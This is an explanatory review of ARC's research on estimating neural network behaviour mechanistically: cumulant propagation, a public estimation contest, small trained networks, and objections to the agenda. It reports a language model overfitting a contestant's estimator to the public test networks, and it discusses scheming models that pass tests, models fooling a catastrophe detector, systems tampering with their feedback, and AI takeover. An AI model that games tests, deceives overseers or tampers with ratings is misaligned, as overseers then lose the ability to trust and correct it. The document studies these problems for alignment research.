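In this version, G does not check that π is true. Suppose T tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. E can detect this and report it, but cannot give a short proof of it. ARC estimates that requiring a proof would increase the time G needs by a factor as large as the number of weights, and does not expect that to be feasible. The developer therefore has to trust E. The guarantee also holds only on average over many possible training runs, while the developer will release the result of one.

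### Cumulants, one layer at a time

ARC's most successful estimator so far is *cumulant propagation*. It tracks a few statistics of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any inputs.

We can calculate a single neuron's average output exactly if its inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Their weighted sum is then also normal with mean 0, and its standard deviation σ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. After the ReLU, the average is σ/√(2π). In the toy network, both middle neurons have weights 1 and −1, so σ = √2. Each averages 0.564, and the output h₁ + h₂ averages 1.128.

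The next layer is harder because h₁ and h₂ are neither normal nor independent. Suppose we add a neuron h₃ = ReLU(−h₁ − h₂). Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, h₃ is always 0. To estimate its average without using this fact, we can pretend that −h₁ − h₂ is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average of its ReLU would then be

μ·Φ(μ/σ) + σ·φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value.

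*Cumulants* are statistics that show how good this approximation is and how to improve it. The first cumulants are the means, and the second are the variances and covariances. The third measure skew, including dependence among three neurons that covariances miss. All cumulants from the third upwards are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal.

| What we keep track of | Estimated average of h₃ |
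| --- | --- |
| Means and variances | 0.104 |
| Also the covariance of h₁ and h₂ | 0.037 |
| Also the third cumulant of their sum | 0.006 |
| True value | 0 |

The covariance is negative because the two neurons are never active together. Including it lowers the variance of the sum from 1.36 to 0.73. The third cumulant then corrects for the sum's long tail on one side. Adding the fourth in the same way gives 0.010, which is slightly worse, so tracking more cumulants does not always help.

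The full algorithm works like this:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Each has variance 1, and all the other cumulants are 0.
2. At each grid of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums. This step introduces no new error.
3. At each ReLU, rewrite the function as a series of Hermite polynomials, which suit normal distributions, and use its first terms to calculate the new cumulants. This step is approximate because the algorithm drops the later terms and all cumulants above some order K.
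4. Repeat for every layer and report the first cumulant of the output.

Dropping the higher cumulants is a presumption of independence, and it works well in wide random networks. In a network of width n, the covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, so terms involving its higher powers are tiny. A neuron's variance does not shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues at ARC handle the terms involving it separately. When they left out this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer fell as the networks got wider.

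The computing resources needed to track cumulants grow quickly with the cumulants' order. A layer of n = 256 neurons has about 65,000 second-order cumulants, 17 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues stored the highest-order cumulants as products of smaller tables, which reduces the resources needed by a factor of about n without changing the answer.

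### Proofs and tests on random networks

ARC first matched sampling on simpler problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues extended this to networks. Running a network of width n once takes on the order of n² operations. Reaching a mean squared error of ε² by sampling takes on the order of 1/ε² runs, or n²/ε² operations in total. Wu and colleagues proved that basic cumulant propagation takes the same order of time, and that the version with the compact tables takes only on the order of n/ε².

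The theorems apply to networks whose depth stays fixed as the width grows, with normally distributed inputs and independent, normally distributed weights. The activation functions must be polynomials, which excludes the ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs to it. The faster time also requires ε² to be at most on the order of 1/n², which at width 256 means matching the accuracy of roughly 65,000 samples or more. The algorithm reads the weights of a particular network, but the theorems bound its average error over many random networks.

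The error grows with depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error divided by the variance of the output is at most c·(L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers, where c depends only on K. They tested the effect of depth in ReLU networks of width 256, comparing methods by the number of arithmetic operations and using 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages.

| Hidden layers | The best versions compared with sampling |
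| --- | --- |
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better, occasionally more |
| 8 | Worse once they include fourth cumulants |

With four layers, the best versions outperformed sampling across computing budgets that ranged over a factor of ten million. The advantage in running time is smaller because ARC's code spends most of its time on a small share of the operations. Wu and colleagues expect better programming to fix this.

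The results on rare events matter more for ARC's plans. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output was the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as much computation as it takes to run 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below one in 5,695. At probabilities 100 times lower, around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error below 30%. It was more accurate than every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than one in 5,695, around two in 100 million.

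In ARC's earlier experiment on small language models, importance sampling performed better than the method closest to ARC's ideas. The new result is much better, but the event was a single weighted sum crossing a threshold in a random network, which has not learned to detect a trigger.

Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, developers can also train networks on them. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent on samples. They suggest this is because the method's guarantees apply only to random weights, and the trained network's weights stop being random as it learns.

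### A contest open to any method

In May 2026, ARC invited outsiders to improve on these results in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which it ran with AIcrowd, a platform for AI contests. Contestants wrote programs to estimate the average activations in the last layer of random ReLU networks. ARC allowed any method, including sampling, but strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. According to AIcrowd, a program's score depended on its mean squared error, with a limited bonus for using less computation.

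AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) set the networks' width at 256 and their depth at 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up round. The computing budget was enough to run each network on about 65,000 inputs. At this depth, sampling did better than ARC had expected. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reported that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

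Many of these methods replaced random inputs with carefully chosen ones. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the direction of the input needs sampling. One entry, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), uses the same 66,048 directions for every network, whatever its weights. The directions are spread so evenly that they give the exact average of any polynomial up to degree 5, as the corners of a regular hexagon do in two dimensions.

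In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with help from a language model. Many of the strongest entries combined well-chosen inputs with some use of the weights, for example to skip neurons that were almost never active. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one entry of this kind and one based on cumulant propagation. The first also used an analytic approximation of the early layers to correct the result, which reduced its error by 17.6%. In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, Pepper (2026) trained a program to update the statistics from layer to layer without sampling.

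| Phase 1 entry | Runs inputs through the network? | Score compared with ordinary sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First on the public leaderboard | Unpublished | 35 times better |
| Team Puffi, combined entry | Yes | 7.1 times better |
| skye_nygaard | Yes | 4.2 times better |
| Team Puffi, cumulant entry | No | 2.6 times worse |
| Pepper | No | 3 times worse |

The leading entry may have made important use of the networks' weights. According to jamesrahenry, another contestant proved that no fixed set of up to 66,048 inputs with non-negative weightings can do noticeably better than skye_nygaard's set, on average over very wide random networks. The leading entry's error was about a fifth of what such sets achieve, which suggests that it adapted to each network, but its method was still unpublished in August. By then, the organisers had removed two entries with even lower errors from the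 leaderboard.

The Phase 1 results are stronger evidence against cumulant propagation at this depth than against mechanistic estimation in general. Team Puffi's cumulant entry had 77% less error than ARC's third-order method on the same networks, mainly because it used little compute to keep some information about fourth cumulants. But according to the census, even if Pepper's program had received the true means and covariances at every layer, it would have scored at most about twice as well as sampling.

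For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of width 1,024, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This reduced the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If ARC's conjecture about depth is right, the error bound for a third-order method fell by a factor of 8³ = 512.

The change had the intended effect. 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes a cumulant-propagation entry that was about tenth on the public leaderboard in September. Its error fell as it kept track of more:

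| What the entry tracked | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Means and covariances | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Also third cumulants | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Also a cheap approximation of fourth cumulants | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

504aldo reports that the finished entry scored about 200 times better than sampling. ARC's published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the computing budget, so most of the work went into reducing its computation. The entry is not purely deductive, because its approximation of the fourth cumulants uses constants fitted to eight example networks. The leaders achieved lower errors with less computation, and 504aldo did not know how.

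These scores come from the public leaderboards, while the prizes depend on networks the contestants had not seen. Even so, the two phases fit the same pattern. When jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with ordinary sampling, sampling overtook the analytic method before 24 layers at width 64, but only at 48 layers or more at width 1,024. The two methods were about equal at the network shape used in Phase 1.

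### Networks that have learned something

For a random network, the explanation π can be empty. No training process selected the weights, so the estimator needs no information beyond the weights themselves. The results so far therefore test methods for using structure that is already visible, but not methods for finding explanations.

Training can make cumulant propagation inaccurate. Gradient descent may adjust the weights so that many small dependencies between neurons add up, and the method may then drop the largest cumulants.

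In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported substantial progress on a very simple trained network. The network has one hidden layer, much wider than the input, whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Gradient descent trains only the weights from this layer to the output. ARC approximates the network's output before the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs, and uses the polynomial's coefficients as π. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside gradient descent.

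Turning the coefficients into an average output requires adding up an infinite series. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the series can be approximated by brute force within the time limit. For a layer that is large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a faster way. ARC had not tested the method in practice and thought it might be slower than sampling. Wu and colleagues' 2026 paper still lists trained networks as a key open problem.

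The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain small trained networks by hand. Its AlgZoo collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest take a sequence of numbers and identify the position of the second-largest. These networks are *recurrent*, meaning they apply the same weights to each number in turn.

ARC considers the ten-weight network of this type fully understood. The next one it studied has 32 weights and four neurons, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every case separately would take too long to count as a good explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries between the cases to reduce the number of checks. The resulting estimate of the network's accuracy was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than for the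 smaller one. It knew enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The network with 432 weights has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately compute. Suppose the network has just read 2, 5, 1 and 4:

| Neuron | What it approximately computes | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 5 |
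| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The maximum minus the latest number | 1 |
| 6 | The same, ignoring the second-latest number | 1 |
| 1 | The same, ignoring the third-latest number | 0 |

Neuron 7 is above zero, so 4 is not the largest number. Neuron 1 is zero, so 4 would be the largest if the 5 were missing. Therefore, 4 is the second-largest number so far. ARC extended this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

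The analysis of the trained network stopped there. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to neurons in the handmade version. It also had no way to account for how the errors in its approximate descriptions combine. Understanding several neurons therefore did not give ARC an adequate estimate of how often the whole network is right.

Sampling easily estimates the network's accuracy. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, and 10,000 runs give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match this with a mechanistic method. To rule out lucky guesses, it suggests testing the method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC said that matching sampling on most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, would be a major research breakthrough. When it announced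 the White-Box Challenge in May 2026, it still described estimation for trained networks as "challenging, even for tiny models".

### What finding an explanation would cost

Christiano is betting that explaining a behaviour takes little more computation than training a model to have it, though he thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true. The best argument for the bet is that most of the search already happens during training. An algorithm that followed training would only have to update its explanation slightly at each step, starting from a random network, which cumulant propagation already handles.

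On this view, ARC's trouble with the 432-weight network is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers analysed the finished weights mostly by hand, and ARC describes that work as a warm-up for automated methods. The network is also recurrent, so the difficulty may not come from training alone. ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder than the ones in the contest, because reusing the same weights can create structure by chance.

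Nobody has shown an explaining algorithm working on a trained network, which is evidence against the bet, although ARC has an unfinished plan for the two-layer case. Analysing networks by hand already takes effort far out of proportion to the computation needed to train them. Several researchers put substantial effort into a network that takes very little computation to train, and they did not finish the analysis.

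A model with a trillion weights is over two billion times as large as that network. This gap would matter little if a single algorithm could build explanations using a fixed multiple of the compute used in training. But if each new kind of structure required a new mathematical idea, as the step from random networks to trained two-layer networks did, closing the gap would be close to hopeless. ARC is counting on a single algorithm, but the work so far looks more like the case where each new kind of structure needs a new idea.

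AI could change this, since progress on these problems has a clear numerical measure. Claude wrote all of the code for 504aldo's entry under one person's direction, and ARC says it ran the contest partly to learn how far language models can get on such problems. The challenge on the 432-weight network uses the same kind of measure. But researchers would have to guard against cheating. According to jamesrahenry's census, GPT-5.5 fitted one contestant's estimator to the public test networks, and the contestant found out by having a second model check GPT-5.5's work.

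Less than even odds therefore seems generous to me on the present evidence.

ARC has succeeded in estimating what random networks do when there is no explanation to find. Its bet, however, is about trained networks, where training has produced something to explain. The largest trained network that ARC says it more or less understands has 32 weights.

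## What an explanation must be told from outside the network

The small networks that ARC has tried to explain fully take random numbers as input, and a simple rule defines the correct output. A language model learns from text that people wrote about the world, and people then use it for particular purposes. Its weights do not contain the reasons the world is as it is, or a definition of what its users would consider a failure.

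### Facts with no explanation inside the network

Given the prompt "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". David Matolcsi uses this example in a series of posts that ARC recommended even though the posts argue against its plans. The full reason for the continuation involves an election, the politics and economy of 2008, and eventually all of history, none of which is in the network. Matolcsi calls such a pattern an *empirical regularity*, and an explanation of GPT-2 has to take it as given.

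It is hard to decide what else an explanation may take as given. Someone could also observe, in test after test, that the model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to. An explanation that takes this pattern as given is no use for alignment, because a scheming model would fit the pattern as well as an honest one.

Refusing to accept any brute facts causes the opposite problem. Suppose a model uses the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has learned nothing that connects them. An explanation that derived both from gravity would seem better, so an algorithm that searches for good explanations might use its compute to rediscover Newton's physics. This could take far more compute than training the model did, and the algorithm might run out before it reached anything related to deception. Matolcsi calls the problem of directing compute to the right questions *capacity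 allocation*. He doesn't think ARC could avoid it by explaining only the model's own thinking, since he expects AI psychology, like human psychology, to be full of facts that the mind itself cannot explain.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, the hope was to find a loss function for explanations that would treat "Obama" after "Barack" like an axiom, but would reward breaking "behaves nicely in tests" into parts such as "wants power" and "looking nice in tests helps it get power". A commenter defended this hope by pointing out that gradient descent already memorises some facts and compresses others into general patterns, without anyone specifying which. A loss for explanations might copy those choices.

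Matolcsi replied that he could see why training produces a useful model of the world, but that the same process does not remove scheming. The search for explanations would have to match training in how well it allocates effort, and it would also have to explain scheming reliably, even where doing so made nothing simpler. The commenter's analogy gives a reason to think a suitable loss exists, but it does not show how to write one down.

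### Tools, websites and other people's goals

An AI agent may run code, search the internet or ask people for help. Its success then depends on whether the code interpreter works, what the websites contain and how people respond. ARC concluded that an explanation could include no more about these things than the model has learned. Matolcsi objected that such an explanation seems to show why the model expects to succeed, while ARC wants to explain why it does succeed.

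*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that using a slow, trusted model would not remove the need for information from outside the network. Suppose a fast model and the trusted one usually give the same answers. If either can search the internet, their agreement is not a purely mathematical fact, because part of the reason for it is on the internet.

Explanations that refer to goals are also a problem because they can leave out how the goal was achieved. Matolcsi expects to find food in a shop each morning because the staff are competent and their job is to stack the shelves, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain such events in a world full of agents. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guarded the diamond or tampered with the cameras. The same ambiguity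 applies to any people the AI hires, or any other AI it builds, to do the job.

Christiano agrees with the last point. He says that if an AI builds another AI, both the developers and the first AI will be uncertain whether the new one is aligned. ARC would offer its methods to AI researchers as it does to human ones, without promising that every later system will be aligned. This limit on ARC's claims is sensible, but it leaves open how far an explanation may rely on the goals of the people and systems around a model.

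### Christiano's replies

Christiano answered the wider objection in 2026, saying that ARC had once expected to treat some logical facts as empirical regularities too, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. This worried him, because anyone who accepts the queen's value as a brute fact has little reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" as one too. ARC now aims to explain everything in a *purely computational system*, in which all the inputs and rules have exact definitions. Given two chess programs, it should be possible to predict how much less often one of them wins after losing its queen more accurately than by playing out games. If ARC failed to do this, it could not excuse the failure by calling the unexplained part a regularity.

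He also thinks ARC no longer has to solve capacity allocation for such systems. ARC now imagines a family of estimators, G_m(X; π), where X is the quantity to estimate, π is the explanation and m is the amount of computation. A network with a trillion weights would have a single π with roughly a trillion parameters, learned during training rather than chosen for a particular question. π would cover the structure the network has learned but leave out the endless unstructured details, and the estimator would work out the relevant ones by using more computation. A very specific question might also need extra advice, about as many bits as it takes to specify the question.

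Wu and colleagues' estimates for wide, shallow random networks support part of this, because they improve with added computation without using any π. A trained network is expected to have a π of about its own size that an algorithm can find, but this has not been shown.

For real data, Christiano wants to learn facts about the data, then take them as given and deduce the model's behaviour from them. For an agent with a calculator, one such fact would be that typing in an expression returns the right result. Ordinary machine learning would find these facts by training on predictions, and would favour simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". Christiano does not expect any sensible learner to adopt "Model M always behaves nicely" as a hypothesis about the data, because it is about as complicated as M itself.

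The faulty toy network illustrates the difference. In all its training pairs, the larger number comes second. Given that fact, the weights imply that h₁ is always 0 and the output is always right. They also imply that the network will fail when the larger number comes first. Someone who instead assumed that the network is right on these data would have nothing left to explain and no warning about the reversed pairs.

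But the hypothesis "M behaves nicely" is complicated only if the learner has to describe M from scratch. ARC's algorithm would already have M's weights, and could state the hypothesis very briefly if it were allowed to refer to them. So ARC has to separate learning facts about the data from analysing the model. This may be hard in reinforcement learning, where the model's actions affect the data.

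Christiano accepts that limited capacity still raises the question of which facts about the data to learn. His answer is to learn everything needed to predict the model's loss. The model learned by lowering that loss, so he thinks these facts would include at least everything it could have learned about its environment. He feels "pretty good" about this, but acknowledges that it has received less attention than the rest of the plan. If ARC fails, he expects it to fail on well-defined systems too. The 10% chance of success he gives in *Returning to ARC* already requires the methods to work on models trained on real-world data.

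Producing the inputs with another network postpones the problem. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a generator turns random noise into pictures of animals and a classifier labels them, so the two together form a purely computational system. Matolcsi and a commenter agreed that this only moves the difficulty to the generator, because developers train it on real pictures and someone still has to explain what it learned.

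One of Matolcsi's former colleagues at ARC also came to agree with him that no realistic alignment application can avoid empirical regularities. The colleague still preferred to work out heuristic explanations first, since having them should make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete, but now thought it worth doing some work on both in parallel.

### Learning about the world from samples

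The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a rule against generalising from samples, but the rule cannot apply to the world. ARC's Michael Winer points out that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. He justifies treating the model and the world differently by noting that gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Nothing has optimised nature in this way, unless someone has poisoned the data.

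His simplest example has an input x that follows a normal distribution with a known variance, here 1, and an unknown mean μ. We have T samples of x and want the average of some function f(x). Instead of averaging f over the samples, Winer would use them only to estimate μ, and then calculate the average of f over a normal distribution with that mean. If g(μ) is the true average of f when the mean is μ, the expected squared errors for large T are about

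- Var(f(x))/T for ordinary sampling
- g′(μ)²/T for learning the mean first

Both shrink at the same rate, but the second is never larger, and the two are equal only when f is a straight line. Here is what this means for 100 samples when the true mean is 0:

| What we want to estimate | True value | Typical error, ordinary sampling | Typical error, learning the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of ReLU(x) | 0.399 | 0.058 | 0.050 |
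| Chance that x is above 3 | 0.00135 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |

The gain is small for the ReLU and large for the rare event. In 87% of cases, none of the 100 samples is above 3, so ordinary sampling gives an estimate of zero. The same samples still give a fairly good estimate of the mean, which can be used to calculate the probability of the rare event.

The calculation depends on the assumption that x is normal. Suppose that one input in a hundred comes from a distribution three times as wide. The chance that x is above 3 is then 0.0029, over twice what the method would give, and using more samples to estimate the mean would not correct the error. The chance of a rare event depends most on the part of the distribution about which samples provide the least information. The same difficulty arises in Matolcsi's example in *Low Probability Estimation*, where three rare properties of prompts may or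 may not occur together.

Winer accepts that the method needs some assumption about the form of the distribution. For richer data, he suggests assuming that a generative network with random weights produced them. He thinks ARC could often beat sampling in such cases, but this depends on the matching sampling principle being true. ARC has spent very little time on the problem, though Winer says it recently went from not knowing how to approach it to having a list of specific technical questions. His distinction between models and nature may weaken as AI systems write more of the text that other systems read.

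### A complete account without a standard

Whether a network has failed depends on what its owner wanted, so even a complete explanation, with all the right facts about the world, cannot settle the question without that information. The faulty toy network outputs x₂ − x₁ for every pair of numbers. This is a mistake if its owner wanted the gap, |x₂ − x₁|, but correct if she wanted the signed difference, even though the explanation of the computation is the same in both cases.

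A commenter on *Returning to ARC* developed this into a general objection in August 2026. They argued that alignment is a relation between the model, the people it serves, what they meant, the circumstances, and the consequences, and not mainly a property of the model. Following an instruction literally might be helpful in one setting and negligent or manipulative in another, depending on facts that are in neither the instruction nor the model.

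To use an explanation for alignment, someone has to decide which differences inside the model matter. A computation can be simplified in endless ways, and a complete account of the mechanism does not determine which simplification corresponds to serving people well. The commenter compared this to asking whether an employee did what a manager intended. The answer depends on the purpose of the request, whether the manager was mistaken, whether the employee could have asked, and how the outcome affected others. The commenter doubted that "what the manager wanted" has any general definition, and complained that alignment researchers tend to hide this problem inside a reward function or catastrophe detector, so that most of the alignment depends on that component.

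The commenter allowed that explanations could give strong assurance about narrower properties, such as whether a system concealed information or took an irreversible action without confirmation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan for rare failures that needs something closer to this than to a general theory of intent. ARC defines a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. It assumes that developers can build a detector with a reasonable chance of catching all such behaviour, and that a model can be useful without ever setting the detector off. People who disagree about what counts as good help can mostly agree that an AI system should not stage a coup, so the objection is much stronger against a claim to have solved alignment in general than against a claim to prevent takeover. But the plan still assumes a detector, which explaining the model does not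 provide.

Another commenter asked what would ensure that a well-specified property keeps its intended meaning when ARC turns an explanation into a loss function. Christiano replied that ARC is starting with computational questions, which have exact meanings, and will then move to observable events, which are still easy to define. The hard part comes later, when ARC wants to refer to something nobody can observe directly or define well. He would like to define the presence of a diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in the observations. He has some ideas about why this should work but calls them "far from a complete story". The commenter then pointed out that a mechanism labelled "diamond" might track pictures of diamonds, or the habits of whoever labelled the data, instead of actual diamonds.

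### When the model can fool the detector

A detector can also be wrong because the model is smarter than the detector. ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* raised this concern in 2021, using the example of futures that look great on camera but are catastrophically bad. If a model can produce such futures, training it to avoid alarms may teach it to fool the detector, no matter how accurately an estimator calculates the alarm rate.

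The Alignment Research Center would first try to make the detector C robust enough that the model M could fool it only by deliberately working out how. It would then explain why C usually stays silent during training, and build an anomaly detector A that returns 1 when C is silent for an unusual reason. Developers would train M to lower

E[max{C(M(x)), A(x)}]

M would then be penalised both for setting off the alarm and for avoiding it in an unusual way. This directly addresses the problem, but it relies on mechanistic anomaly detection, for which ARC has no working method. It also fails if M regularly fooled C during training, because deception would then be part of the usual reason.

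Building C may be difficult too. It might consist of many copies of a weaker, trusted model that debate one another for a very long time. Matolcsi asks whether the copies would still be trustworthy, and remembers only a vague proposal for checking. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

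### Leaving the judgement to people

Developers might avoid defining good outcomes by leaving the hard judgements to people. In the version Winer finds most plausible, an AI system would help its user stay safe and learn about the world, based on the user's current preferences. On hard questions the user cannot yet answer, it would defer to the user's future self.

One way to do this is a year at a time. If a person in 2028 judged that 2029 was going well, a person in 2029 would then judge whether 2030 looks good. This resembles how people already plan their lives, and nobody has to evaluate a distant future they could not understand. But mistakes can accumulate. If the AI had a 1% chance of corrupting the person's judgement each year, the chance of this happening within 30 years would be about 26%.

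The user's later approval is therefore useful only if the AI did not manipulate the user into giving it. Winer wants *decoupled feedback* for this reason. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a version for reinforcement learning in which the system chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and learns from people's rating of the other.

Suppose people would rate helping at 0.8 and tampering at 0, but whenever the system tampers, it receives a rating of 1 instead. The system currently tampers 10% of the time.

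| What the system learns from | Average rating for helping | Average rating for tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rating of the action it carried out | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The rating of an independently chosen action | 0.82 | 0.10 |

With ordinary feedback, tampering always gets the top rating, so training reinforces it. Decoupled feedback gives tampering no advantage over helping, because tampering then inflates the rating of whichever action the system happened to ask about.

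This works in the example because the tampering lasts only one step and affects every rating the same way. If it were permanent, all later ratings would be 1 and the system would learn nothing from them. When an AI changes a user's opinions, that change may also be permanent. People also have to rate an action without seeing its results, which is hardest for the complicated plans that developers worry about most. Winer calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem", and says that ARC's tools would have to deal with it.

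Christiano proposes estimating whether an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which also leaves the judgement to people. Because a model might deceive the investigators, he suggests the harder task of estimating what a big investigation would find if someone first shut down all the AI systems when the evidence was most damning. He thinks reliable answers would provide most of what ARC wants, and that getting them would mean solving the core difficulties of alignment. He still calls the approach "far from bulletproof", because a takeover might leave nothing for even that investigation to find.

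This partly answers the objection about relations, since the investigators would bring their own understanding of what people intended and what the circumstances were. But analysing the model's weights cannot reveal what the investigators would conclude, because that is a fact about people. An estimator would need a model of the investigators, learned from data about how people judge things, and it would have to stay accurate in situations nobody has seen. Christiano acknowledges in the same thread that ARC will have to describe the real world with learned hypotheses that generalise well. ARC would still depend on that generalisation, although it would no longer have to bet on how an AI agent generalises.

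Winer suspects that if ARC's tools work at all, developers could use them to train a model to defer either to its user's future self or to its best guess about an idealised version of that person. He admits that ARC hasn't worked out how, and won't be able to test such methods for years. He considers the question of what to align a model to "the most neglected part of ARC's agenda". Working on it requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent knowledge of the rest of alignment research, and few people have both. Winer hopes to learn enough to start on it seriously himself.
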